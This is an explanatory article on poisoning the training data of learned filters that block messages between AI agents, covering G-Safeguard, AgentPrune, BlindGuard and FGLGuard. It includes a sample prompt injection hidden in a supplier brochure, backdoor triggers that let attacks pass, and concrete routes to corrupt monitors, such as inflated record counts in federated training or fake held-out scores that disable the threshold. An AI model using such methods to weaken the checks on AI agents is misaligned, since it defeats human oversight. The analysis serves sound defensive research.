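# Training-data poisoning of learned safety filters, including models that block links between AI agents

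## What does it mean to poison a learned safety filter?

A safety filter is a component that allows or blocks an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or messages. Programmers can write its rules by hand, such as a list of forbidden words, or they can train it by labeling examples as harmless or harmful and fitting a model that should judge new cases correctly. Training-data poisoning means deliberately corrupting those examples so that the trained filter makes wrong decisions. Researchers have done this to spam filters, malware detectors and the classifiers that guard chatbots. A newer kind of filter monitors a group of AI agents and controls which agents can send messages to each other. No published experiment seems to have poisoned one of these, so predictions about the effects have to rely on the filter's design and on what happened to other filters.

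Suppose a company gives a purchasing job to four AI agents, each a language model with its own instructions and tools. A reader opens suppliers' documents, an analyst compares the offers, a buyer can place orders, and a writer drafts a summary for the staff. One supplier has hidden a line in its brochure telling any AI that reads it to recommend that supplier and order at once. The reader treats the line as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection, and repeats it as advice in its next message to the analyst. If the analyst accepts the advice, the buyer receives it with no sign of where it came from. *PropGuard* (2026), which proposes a defense for such systems, describes the same pattern, in which an attacker reaches a few agents through their prompts, memory or tools and the influence spreads to agents that never touched the malicious material. The output of a trained filter between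 the agents determines whether the reader's messages go through.

### Links, scores and two kinds of error

An agent graph describes such a group. The agents are nodes, and the channels between them are directed links, which is also how *INFA-Guard* (2026), another defence for groups of agents, sets out the problem. The purchasing group has four links: reader to analyst, reader to writer, analyst to buyer, analyst to writer. Four agents could have as many as twelve, since *n* agents allow *n*(*n* − 1) directed links. Researchers usually store the graph as a table of zeros and ones. In *Adaptive Graph Pruning for Multi-Agent Communication* (2025) the entry *A*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if and only if messages may flow from agent *i* to agent *j*. (*INFA-Guard* puts the receiver's index first, a trap for anyone comparing the two.)

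The edge mask is a second set of zeros and ones, with one allow-or-block decision for each link. A message travels only where both the graph and the mask have a 1. To isolate the reader, the mask needs a 0 on the reader's two outgoing links and a 1 on the other two. *Cut the Crap* (2024) introduced a "trainable communication graph mask" largely to save money by removing messages that added nothing to the agents' work. It also found that the pruned groups withstood some attacks better. An edge-masking model is a trained model that produces such a mask. It may score each link, or it may score the agents and cut the links of those it flags. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach and cuts a flagged agent's outgoing links.

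To build a learned safety filter, developers collect records of agents talking to each other, label them, and split them into training, validation and test sets. They use the training set to fit the model's internal parameters. They use the validation set to make choices that the fitting leaves open, such as how suspicious a message has to look before the filter blocks it. They keep the test set aside until the end, then use it to estimate how well the filter will do on cases it has not seen.

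The model gives each link or agent a risk score, typically between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks any that score at or above a decision threshold. Lowering the threshold causes more false blocks, in which a harmless message never arrives, while raising it causes more missed threats, in which a harmful message gets through. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the model scores every harmful link or agent higher than every harmless one.

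Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning*, make the trade explicit for FGLGuard, a filter that scores agents in an agent graph. They choose the threshold *τ* on validation data by solving

maximise recall(*τ*) subject to false-block rate(*τ*) ≤ *ρ*

where recall is the share of unsafe cases the filter catches and *ρ* is the share of harmless cases the operator will tolerate losing. They set *ρ* at 10% in their main detection experiments and at 5% when they measured the effect on ordinary work. The budget is there because users switch off guards that get in their way. It has to be tight, too. Suppose 1,000 messages pass and ten are malicious: a 5% false-block rate stops about fifty harmless messages, five for every malicious one in the whole batch. The threshold can also fail in the other direction.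 In one of their comparisons, a filter carried over from other kinds of task ended up with a threshold of 1.0, and it never blocked anything.

### Three aims

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, defines poisoning as manipulating the training data to compromise a model's performance at test time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) adds that the attacker does this by inserting training examples or modifying existing ones. Some attackers can also set the labels, while others can only supply content that someone else's process labels. The poisoning rate is the fraction of training examples that are poisoned. An honest labelling mistake can do similar harm, but it isn't poisoning because nobody made it in order to affect the model.

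The attacker's goal determines where the filter makes errors. The crudest goal is to reduce accuracy overall, which NIST calls availability poisoning. A link-blocking filter poisoned this way might cut harmless links throughout the graph. The analyst agent would stop receiving messages from the reader agent, the buyer agent would stop receiving them from the analyst, and someone might turn the filter off within a day. An early attack on spam filters had the same aim and made them discard more legitimate mail.

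In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) poisoned a classifier that detects jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's refusals. With 1% of the training examples poisoned, the classifier flagged up to 88% of ordinary harmless queries. The researchers also point out that an operator facing many false blocks may raise the threshold for blocking instead of switching the filter off, which lets real jailbreaks through. NIST says that standard performance metrics usually reveal damage on this scale.

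A more careful attacker confines the errors to a chosen group of inputs. NIST classifies this as targeted poisoning, which may affect a few specific inputs or a whole subpopulation that shares some feature. In the purchasing case, a rival supplier might want the filter to block every message that mentions a certain competitor. The analyst would then never see the competitor's offers, while the filter would treat other messages as before. An attacker could also make the filter pass every message about one supplier, harmful or not. Huang and colleagues produced the first effect in their classifier. After poisoning aimed at one product name, it flagged 95% of harmless queries that mentioned ChatGPT and fewer than 12% of those that mentioned Claude or Gemini. They note that the operator is less likely to detect the poisoning when the target is narrower.

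A backdoor is a learned wrong response that appears only when the input has a particular feature, the trigger. A backdoored link filter would cut the reader's links whenever the reader passed on a malicious instruction, unless the message also contained the trigger, say a certain order reference. In *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) contrast backdoors with the cruder method of flipping labels, which degrades overall performance, whereas a backdoor leaves accuracy on clean inputs intact. A backdoored model can therefore do as well as an unpoisoned one on an ordinary test, so the survey's word "performance" needs a broad reading. The classifier that Huang and colleagues poisoned missed up to 96% of jailbreaks when the trigger was present, again at a poisoning rate of 1%, or about 60 of the 6,000 training examples.

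Targeting a chosen group differs from planting a backdoor mostly in who supplies the feature that makes the filter fail. Customers mention the competitor on their own, so the filter keeps misclassifying their messages even after the attacker is gone. A backdoor has no effect until someone puts the trigger into a message, so the attacker needs a way to reach the filter's input after training. In practice the two can overlap, because innocent users will occasionally set off a trigger that is a common phrase.

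### Attacks that look similar

Poisoning happens before the filter is deployed. NIST separates attacks in the training stage from attacks in the deployment stage, after the model's parameters are fixed, and uses the word evasion for inputs built to fool a finished model. The supplier in the purchasing case could use evasion by leaving the training data alone and disguising its message so that a sound filter gives it a low score. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) shows that attackers can deceive link-pruning filters at run time without touching their training data.

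Retraining on clean data can remove the effect of poisoned examples, but it does nothing about an attack that never depended on them. Backdoors make the diagnosis harder because they need control of both the training data and the later input, and NIST describes them as the only attacks in the literature that do. A single message that gets past the filter looks much the same to an investigator whether or not the training data was poisoned. The clearest test requires a second filter of the same design, trained on data known to be sound, which few operators will have. If the second filter reliably blocks the message and the first reliably lets it through, the first filter's training data is the most likely cause.

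Memory poisoning differs from filter poisoning because it corrupts an agent and leaves the filter intact. Wang and colleagues describe an agent as a base language model, a role, a memory and a set of tools. Someone who plants a false note in the analyst's memory, for instance that management has already approved the supplier, has corrupted the analyst, and the filter's job is to catch the resulting messages. The two attacks are easy to confuse because developers deliberately record agents with poisoned memories and train filters on the recordings. Those recordings belong in the training set and don't poison it, as long as their labels are right.

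An attacker might also poison the language model inside an agent. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with as few as 250 documents in the pretraining data. A trigger phrase then made the models produce gibberish. If the analyst ran on a model like that, the fault would be in the analyst, and a sound filter could still cut its links once its messages went wrong. The distinction between a poisoned agent and a poisoned filter is less clear when the filter is itself a language model, as the jailbreak classifier of Huang and colleagues was. In principle, the underlying model could already contain a backdoor before anyone assembles the filter's own training set.

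### Why attackers would go after the filter

Designers build the rest of a system on the assumption that its filter works. In the purchasing case, they let the buyer place orders because only vetted messages were supposed to reach it. An attacker who corrupts one agent controls that agent's messages, but the filter may still stop them. Corrupting the filter could let through messages from any compromised agent, provided they fit the error the filter learned. Some designs also give false blocks a chance of correction that missed threats lack. In FGLGuard, as Yu and colleagues describe it, an output that scores below the threshold is released immediately, while a blocked output is rewritten and scored again.

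The errors are also hard to notice, so user complaints may be a poor way to detect them. Users complain when a chatbot writes gibberish, but when a link filter wrongly blocks the reader's message, the analyst finishes the comparison without it and the staff get a summary that looks complete. A missed threat is logged as "allowed", like thousands of correct entries, and nobody will find it without rechecking the allowed traffic. This is an inference from how such filters work, since nobody seems to have measured how long a poisoned link filter would go undetected.

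According to NIST, the earliest known poisoning attack was in 2006, against a security system that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. NIST also describes how attackers can poison the detectors that guard industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because normal readings drift over time. An attacker who can influence the readings used for retraining can train the detector to accept a later attack as normal.

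Filters for agent groups may well have the same weakness. Yu and colleagues tested Wang and colleagues' detector on a new collection of agent conversations. Trained on its original synthetic data, the detector scored 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same design scored 0.70 after retraining on records from the new setting. Operators therefore have good reason to train filters on local traffic, some of which may come from the people the filters are supposed to stop.

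## How does an edge-masking model learn which links to block, and where can bad examples enter?

Wang and colleagues built G-Safeguard to run at the end of every round of conversation between agents. It uses the round's messages to score each agent, then turns the scores into an edge mask for the next round. Most of this computation depends on parameters fitted to labelled conversations, so those conversations largely determine which agents it later cuts off. Other edge-masking models learn from whether the group solved its task, or from traffic that the operator believes to be normal. The choice of training material also determines who could corrupt the model.

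### From messages to a mask

The process starts with a text encoder, a language model that someone else has trained to turn a passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Wang and colleagues use encoders such as Sentence-BERT and MiniLM. Each agent gets an embedding of what it has said so far, and each link gets one that combines the messages sent along it.

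A graph neural network, which is a model that works on nodes and links, then passes information between neighbours. At each layer *l* it updates the embedding *h*<sub>i</sub> of agent *i*:

*h*<sub>i</sub><sup>(l)</sup> = COMB( *h*<sub>i</sub><sup>(l−1)</sup>, AGGR{ ψ(*h*<sub>j</sub><sup>(l−1)</sup>, *e*<sub>ji</sub>) for every agent *j* that sends to *i* } )

Here *e*<sub>ji</sub> is the embedding of the link from *j* to *i*. The function ψ combines the sender's embedding with the link's, AGGR pools the results from all senders, and COMB merges that pool with the agent's own embedding. After one layer, an agent's embedding reflects the agents that send to it directly. After two layers, it also reflects the agents that send to those senders. In the purchasing group, the analyst's advice to order at once might look ordinary by itself but much less ordinary next to the reader's message, which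 contained the same words.

The score is the model's estimate of the probability that agent *i* is under attack:

*p*<sub>i</sub> = σ( *f*(*h*<sub>i</sub><sup>(L)</sup>) ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

*L* is the number of layers, *f* is a learned function that reduces the final embedding to a single number, and σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. If *E* is the set of links due to operate in the next round and *F* is the set of agents that G-Safeguard flags, the pruning step is

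*E* ← *E* \ { (*i*, *j*) : *i* ∈ *F* }

A model that gives each agent a single score must block or keep all of that agent's outgoing links together. Four agents with all twelve possible links between them have 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 possible masks, but such a model can produce only 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 of them. An attacker who can shift one agent's score past the threshold can block or unblock all of that agent's outgoing links.

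Training needs a label *y*<sub>i</sub> for each agent, 1 if it is under attack and 0 if it isn't. The model's parameters are then adjusted to reduce the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all agents and rounds in the training set:

loss = −average of [ *y*<sub>i</sub> ln *p*<sub>i</sub> + (1 − *y*<sub>i</sub>) ln(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>) ]

The loss is small when attacked agents get scores near 1 and the others get scores near 0. A confident score that contradicts the agent's label makes the loss very large.

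### One round on a chain

Suppose three agents form a chain, A → B → C. In the purchasing group, these could be the reader, the analyst and the buyer. Each agent acts after the agents that send to it, so A writes first, B reads A's message and writes its own, and C reads B's. At the end of the round, the filter scores A at 0.1, B at 0.8 and C at 0.3. Wang and colleagues specify no threshold, so this example assumes the operator chose 0.5. Only B reaches that threshold, so the mask blocks B → C and keeps A → B. In the second round, B still receives A's message, but C receives no messages.

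The filter cuts the link only after C has read B's first message. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that by the time the filter identifies an attacker, the attack has already compromised some agents. The filter is meant to stop it from spreading further.

Suppose the same round is part of the training set, with B correctly labelled as the attacker. The three agents contribute −ln 0.9, −ln 0.8 and −ln 0.7 to the loss, an average of 0.23. If someone changes B's label to harmless, B's contribution rises from 0.22 to 1.61 (−ln 0.2), and the average rises to 0.69. Training then reduces the loss by lowering the scores of B and of agents that resemble it.

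### Staged attackers and their labels

To get labelled data, Wang and colleagues staged attacks. They generated agent graphs ranging from sparse to fully connected and combined them with questions from CSQA (common sense), MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics), three public collections. They sampled 800 combinations and had groups of agents discuss the questions over several rounds. Some agents had secret instructions to attack. On multiple-choice questions, the attacker had to argue for a supplied answer without revealing where it came from. On mathematics questions, it had to contradict the other agents even when they were right. In other discussions, the attacker passed on an instruction hidden in a tool's output, or argued from false passages that the researchers had put in its memory.

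Staging the attacks makes the data easier to label, because the researchers know which agents they told to attack and nobody has to read the conversations. But a label based on an agent's role can differ from one based on its behaviour. An agent told to attack may write something harmless, and an honest agent may repeat the attacker's answer. G-Safeguard's formal description counts agents that fall for an attack as attacked, while the account of its training data mentions only the assigned attackers. Anyone checking such a data set for tampered labels would need to know which rule the labels follow.

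The filter works well when the test attacks resemble the training attacks. Wang and colleagues measure the share of agents that behave maliciously or answer wrongly, which is above zero even before an attack spreads because agents make ordinary mistakes. When GPT-4o-mini agents arranged in a star answered common-sense questions, the share rose from 29% to 49% over three rounds without the filter and was still 29% with it. For DeepSeek-V3 agents with random links, it rose from 24% to 76% without the filter but ended at 32% with it. A filter trained on groups of eight agents also worked in larger groups. In a group of 65, the share after three rounds was 12% with the filter and 51% without it.

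But when the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and the attack came through a tool, the groups with the filter did worse than the unprotected ones in all four arrangements that Wang and colleagues tested. In the chain, for example, the share was 29% with the filter and 21% without it.

A harder test is an attack of a kind the filter has never seen. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, ran this test on G-Safeguard and measured its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the filter scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. G-Safeguard scored between 0.93 and 1.00 in their main comparison, where it was trained on labelled attack data. When they trained it on prompt injection and tested it on memory attacks, it scored between 0.60 and 0.64.

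### Learning a mask from task success

AgentPrune, the system proposed in *Cut the Crap*, learns without attack labels. It gives each possible link an adjustable number *z*<sub>ij</sub>, and before each run it opens the link with probability σ(*z*<sub>ij</sub>). The agents attempt a task, an evaluator scores their answer, and training raises the expected score. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, follow the same set-up, with one set of numbers for messages within a round and another for messages between rounds. They train it with REINFORCE, a standard method of learning from trial and error. In its simplest form, each run changes every link's number by

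Δ*z*<sub>ij</sub> = *η* · *r* · ( *m*<sub>ij</sub> − σ(*z*<sub>ij</sub>) )

where *r* is the task score, *m*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the link was open and 0 if it was closed, and *η* sets the size of the step. If the group succeeds, the links that were open become more likely to open again and the closed ones become less likely to. If it fails and scores zero, nothing changes.

A mask learned this way doesn't depend on what the agents write. It can learn to isolate an agent that regularly misleads the others, but it can't react when a trusted agent suddenly passes on a malicious instruction. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists AgentPrune with several other methods that reduce communication between agents.

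These masks are sensitive to their training tasks even when nobody is attacking the training data. Yang and colleagues used six agents, three of them told to mislead the others, and trained the mask on ten randomly chosen tasks. Accuracy on exam questions then ranged from 68.6% to 82.4% across runs. Without training, it ranged from 70.6% to 79.1%, so part of the spread comes from the agents' own randomness, but the worst trained run was below the worst untrained one. Adding more random tasks didn't reliably help.

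Yang and colleagues propose choosing the tasks more carefully. From a pool of 1,000, they pick 50 that cover the range of topics, estimate how much some of these would change the mask, and keep the ten with the largest estimated effect. A task has no estimated effect if every trial version of the mask solves it or every version fails, so the method favours tasks that only some versions solve. Average accuracy rose from 76.9% to 78.3%, and the worst run reached 75.8%. The average gain may be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. The experiment shows that ordinary differences in training material can matter, but all of its tasks were genuine, so it did not test the effect of a task deliberately chosen to do harm.

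### Learning what normal traffic looks like

Real attacks are rare and often disguised, which makes labelled examples of them hard to collect. Miao and colleagues therefore designed BlindGuard to train on normal conversations alone. It describes each agent by three embeddings: the agent's own message, the average over its neighbours and the average over the whole group. To get examples of abnormal behaviour, it picks some normal agents at random and corrupts the embeddings of their messages:

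*x*′ = *x* + *α*‖*x*‖ · *u*

Here *x* is the original embedding, ‖*x*‖ is its length, *u* is a random unit vector, and *α* controls the strength of the noise. Training pulls the representations of normal agents together and pushes the corrupted ones away from them. After training, an agent's anomaly score is the negative of its average similarity to all the agents in the group, so an agent unlike the rest scores high.

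BlindGuard scored between 0.73 and 0.79 on the memory attacks that were new to both filters, well above G-Safeguard. It did worse than G-Safeguard on attacks that G-Safeguard had seen labelled examples of. BlindGuard's test was also easier than real use, because each group had exactly three malicious agents and the filter cut off the three with the highest scores, whereas an operator wouldn't normally know how many to cut off.

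The approach also assumes that a harmful agent stands out from its group. Yu and colleagues found that this often fails when unsafe behaviour arises during a task rather than from an attacker planted by researchers. BlindGuard's AUROC was 0.46 on Agent-SafetyBench, a set of 2,000 agent safety tasks, and 0.28 on R-Judge, a collection of recorded conversations. Random guessing would score 0.5. They explain that agents in an unsafe conversation tend to drift in the same direction, so none stands out.

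### Training one filter across several organisations

Yu and colleagues designed FGLGuard, published in September 2026, for operators who can't share their records because they contain private prompts and business information. FGLGuard uses federated learning, in which each operator trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting parameters to a central server. The server averages the parameters and returns the shared model for another round. Most of the experiments simulated four operators and ran for 40 rounds. To keep the copies from becoming too different, each operator's training loss includes a penalty that grows with the distance between its parameters and the shared ones.

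The server's average gives operator *k* the weight

*α*<sub>k</sub> = (1 / *D*) · (*N*<sub>k</sub> / total *N* in the same domain)

where *D* is the number of domains, meaning kinds of work or data, and *N*<sub>k</sub> is the number of agent records that operator *k* holds. Each domain gets the same total weight, so a large operator in one domain can't drown out a small one in another.

A second AI model, the judge, reads each complete episode and labels it safe or unsafe. FGLGuard copies this label to every agent in the episode. Labelling only the agent that gave the final answer instead made almost no difference to the AUROC (0.705 against 0.708).

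The case for local training rests on the poor result of a ready-made G-Safeguard on new conversations from Agent-SafetyBench. Its AUROC was 0.999 on synthetic tool attacks like those in its training data, but only 0.51 on the new conversations, barely better than chance. Local retraining raised the score on the new conversations to 0.70, and Yu and colleagues got 0.73 with FGLGuard, without pooling anyone's data. At 0.70, the filter still ranks a harmless case above a harmful one three times in ten.

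They also tested FGLGuard on live attacks in AgentDojo, a test environment where a program checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. The attack success rate fell from 0.401 without a filter to 0.230 with FGLGuard, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. The agents also completed more of their legitimate tasks, with the rate rising from 0.575 to 0.650. These live results come from a single random seed.

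FGLGuard uses the scores differently from G-Safeguard. Before an agent takes an important action, FGLGuard compares the threshold with the highest score among that agent and the agents that send to it. In the chain above, C has a score of 0.3, but B, which sends to C, has a score of 0.8, so FGLGuard would block C's answer. When Yu and colleagues deployed FGLGuard on Agent-SafetyBench, it blocked or rewrote final answers and left the links between agents open. Its live results therefore don't measure the effect of cutting links, although it is closely related to edge-masking models.

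How good are the judge's labels? Yu and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5, relabel samples of 100 episodes and measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They report values of 0.38 to 0.43. If each judge called half of the episodes unsafe, a kappa of 0.4 would mean that they disagreed on 30 episodes in 100. The ranking of the filters was the same under both judges, so the comparison between filters seems to hold up. For individual training labels the result is less reassuring, because a handful of deliberately wrong labels would be hard to tell apart from this much honest disagreement.

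### Where bad examples can enter

The table lists the most direct ways bad examples could enter each design's training data. These routes follow from how the designs work, but none of these researchers tested the effect of poisoning their own filter's training data.

| Design | Learns from | Where bad data could enter | Who could put it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Staged conversations with assigned attackers | The generated conversations or their labels | Someone who supplies or edits the recordings |
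| AgentPrune and similar masks | Success on a set of tasks | The tasks, the reference answers or the evaluator | Someone who contributes tasks or controls the scoring |
| BlindGuard | Traffic presumed to be normal | Attacks that nobody noticed in that traffic | Anyone whose text reaches the agents during recording |
| FGLGuard | Local episodes labelled by a judge model | The episodes, the judge's labels or a participant's reports to the server | Anyone whose text reaches the agents, or a participating operator |

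Staged data is the hardest for an outsider to tamper with if the developers generate it themselves. The risk grows if they download recordings that somebody else made, because an attacker could swap a few labels or add conversations in which an agent assigned to attack always uses a certain phrase and is labeled harmless.

A mask trained on task success is vulnerable because it learns from few tasks. If there are ten, one bad task is a poisoning rate of 10%. An attacker could contribute a question with a false reference answer and also control an agent that argues for that answer. The group would score a success whenever that agent persuaded the others, so training would make its outgoing links more likely to open. Careful task selection may not prevent this. Yang and colleagues warn that an unusual task can seem highly informative without being useful, and they rely on the first stage of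 selection to keep such tasks out. But that stage starts from a central task and then repeatedly adds the task least like those already chosen, so it could favour a deliberately strange one. Nobody appears to have tested how the selection method handles such a task.

BlindGuard needs no labels, so attackers cannot target the labelling step, but there are also no labellers who might notice an attack in the data. If the supposedly normal traffic includes agents that pass on malicious instructions, the training objective pulls their representations towards those of honest agents, so later attacks of the same sort should look less abnormal.

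FGLGuard's judge reads text that an attacker may have written. An attacker who can't edit labels could try to write messages that make the judge assign the wrong label, for example by presenting a forbidden purchase as already approved. In a group of four agents, each mistake produces four wrong labels because FGLGuard copies the episode's label to every agent.

A dishonest participant in the federation can interfere more directly, by training on false labels or sending altered parameters. Yu and colleagues prove that the weighting gives a participant no extra influence if it splits itself into several smaller ones in the same domain. But each participant reports its own number of records, and the published procedure has no step to verify it. Four equal participants in one domain would each have a weight of 25%. If one of them claimed nine times its true number of records, its weight would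 rise to 75%. A weighted average doesn't limit the influence of any one participant, though some other ways of combining updates do.

Bad examples can also enter when the server sets the threshold, even if every participant trains honestly. The server chooses the threshold using scores and labels that participants report for episodes they held back from training. The Agent-SafetyBench experiments had about 160 of these episodes, roughly 88 of them harmless. With a false-block budget of 10%, the threshold may block at most eight harmless episodes. A participant that reported nine harmless episodes with scores of 0.99 would rule out every threshold up to 0.99, and the shared filter would then block almost nothing. The server couldn't check the report, because the design keeps the underlying episodes private.

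This is calculated from the published procedure, not measured in an attack. Neither the main paper nor its supplement tests a malicious participant. Yu and colleagues did test honest participants whose data differed greatly from one another. In the most extreme case, where half of the participants had no unsafe episodes, FGLGuard's AUROC fell to 0.58.

G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and FGLGuard also depend on a pretrained text encoder, which BlindGuard and FGLGuard keep fixed while training the filter. If someone had tampered with the encoder so that a certain phrase always produced a harmless-looking embedding, the filter might miss messages with that phrase even though its own training examples were sound. AgentPrune's mask doesn't use embeddings of the agents' messages, although Yang and colleagues use an encoder when they choose training tasks.

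### Retraining gives outsiders a way in

If a filter worked everywhere without retraining, its developers could keep the training data to themselves. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that this is possible. They trained G-Safeguard only on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents, and it often worked for other language models and for much larger groups, though the tests used the same kinds of staged attack as the training. When Yu and colleagues changed the kind of unsafe behaviour by testing filters on domains other than the one used for training, the average AUROC in each domain was between 0.54 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

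Changes to the agent graph can have a similar effect. A filter trained on randomly linked groups scored 0.85 on chains, but one trained on chains scored only 0.56 on randomly linked groups. An operator may need to retrain the filter after reorganising its agents or giving them a new kind of work.

Each retraining on deployment records lets in text from people outside the organisation. In the purchasing group, a supplier uploads a brochure, the reader quotes it in a message to the analyst, and the system records the conversation. The judge labels the episode and the operator adds it to the next training set. The supplier has contributed a training example without access to the company's computers. It controls the wording, though not the label, and can send as many brochures as the company will accept. Yu and colleagues describe the judge's labels as free because the judge already runs on every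 episode. Automatic labelling also makes it easy to retrain without anyone reading the examples.

Operators might avoid some of this exposure by staging attacks in their own systems, using their own agents and documents, so that they control both the content and the labels. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether a filter trained this way would recognise unsafe behaviour in real use, so it isn't clear how much accuracy an operator would lose by keeping outsiders' text out of the training set.

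## How can a few bad examples change a filter's decisions?

An outsider who gets text into a filter's training set still doesn't control the training. The operator picks the model and fits it, and the attacker gains only if the fitted model makes the errors that the attacker wanted. Researchers write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

choose *D*<sub>p</sub> to maximise *G*(*θ*\*)

where *θ*\* is the *θ* that minimises *L*(*θ*; *D*<sub>c</sub> ∪ *D*<sub>p</sub>)

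and |*D*<sub>p</sub>| ≤ *ε* · |*D*<sub>c</sub>|

*D*<sub>c</sub> is the set of clean training examples, *D*<sub>p</sub> is the set of poisoned ones, and ∪ means that the defender trains on both. *θ* is the model's adjustable parameters, *θ*\* is their values after training, and *L* is the training loss, such as cross-entropy. *G* is the attacker's gain, for instance the share of one supplier's malicious messages that the trained filter lets through. The last line gives the attacker's budget, where |*D*| is the number of examples in a set. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) also sets the budget as a fraction *ε* of the existing training set. With 10,000 clean examples and *ε* = 0.01, the attacker may add 100.

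The poisoned examples affect *G* only through *θ*\*, as *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) stresses, so the attacker has to predict how training will respond to them. To check one candidate set exactly, the attacker must train a whole model on it. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) notes that two-level problems are NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves all of them in reasonable time. Attackers therefore approximate. One method in the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) runs a few steps of training on the candidate examples, then works backwards through those steps to see which changes would increase the gain. The survey treats cruder attacks as rough solutions to the same problem. Slipping a few mislabelled brochures into the training data without predicting their effect would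 be a poor solution of this kind.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used an early version of this approach. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, and its solution shifts smoothly when one training point moves slightly. The researchers copied an example from one class and gave it the other class's label. They then moved it step by step in whichever direction most increased the error on 500 validation examples, updating the machine after each step. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 clean training examples, one such point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping the label without moving the point did much less damage. They assumed the attacker knew the whole training set, which they admit is generally unrealistic, though an attacker could use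 similar data instead.

### Moving the boundary

A simple filter shows how bad examples can shift a decision. Suppose it gives each message one score, such as how strongly the message urges the next agent to act. The training set has 100 harmless messages with an average score of 0 and 100 attacks with an average score of 4. Training computes the two averages and sets the threshold halfway between them, at 2.

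An attacker now adds ten messages that score 10 and carry the label "harmless". The attacks still average 4, but the other average moves:

harmless average = (100 × 0 + 10 × 10) / 110 ≈ 0.91

threshold = (0.91 + 4) / 2 ≈ 2.45

An attack that scores 2.3 would have exceeded the old threshold but now passes. The poisoning rate is 10 in 210, or 4.8%.

The shift affects every message near the boundary, whoever sent it. If the scores for attacks and for harmless messages each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the filter now misses 6.1% of attacks, up from 2.3%, and blocks 0.7% of harmless messages, down from 2.3%. An operator who compared these figures with last month's might well notice the change.

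The amount of clean data matters a great deal here. With *n* harmless examples averaging 0 and *m* poisoned ones at score *v*, the threshold moves by

½ · *m v* / (*n* + *m*)

With 1,000 harmless examples instead of 100, the same ten poisoned examples raise the threshold only to 2.05, so the filter still blocks the attack, which scores 2.3. To raise the threshold to 2.45, the attacker needs 100 poisoned examples, or ten with scores of about 92. The operator can limit the second option by capping extreme scores. In the original case, a cap of 5 would have held the threshold down to 2.23.

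In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied a closely related detector that flags whatever lies too far from the average of past traffic. They proved that an unconstrained attacker can poison it effectively, and that suitable constraints put a strict upper limit on the attacker's gain. They considered constraints on the attacker's share of the traffic and on the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm limit presumably helps because moving the average away from ordinary traffic makes that traffic look abnormal.

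Neural filters don't set thresholds by averaging, so the exact numbers don't apply to them. But when clean and poisoned examples give similar messages different labels, they still have opposing effects on training, and more clean examples make the filter more likely to keep its old boundary.

### A feature that clean data never uses

A backdoor can avoid that competition. Give the filter a second number, *x*<sub>2</sub>, which is 1 if a message contains a particular order reference and 0 if it doesn't. The filter computes

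*s* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *b*

and blocks the message if *s* is 0 or more. Here *x*<sub>1</sub> is the urging score from before, *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> are learned weights, and *b* is a learned constant. Suppose the order reference never occurs in the clean data. Filters A and B below both have *w*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *b* = −2, but A has *w*<sub>2</sub> = 0 and B has *w*<sub>2</sub> = −5.

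| Message | *x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical harmless message | 0 | 0 | −2, allow | −2, allow |
| Typical attack | 4 | 0 | 2, block | 2, block |
| Attack with the order reference | 4 | 1 | 2, block | −3, allow |

The two filters give the same result on every clean message, because *w*<sub>2</sub> is always multiplied by zero. Adding more clean messages to the training data, however many, would not favor either filter, and testing only on clean messages would not reveal the difference between them.

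A few poisoned examples can settle the choice. If training uses the cross-entropy loss and takes one example at a time, each example changes *w*<sub>2</sub> by

Δ*w*<sub>2</sub> = −*η* · (*p* − *y*) · *x*<sub>2</sub>

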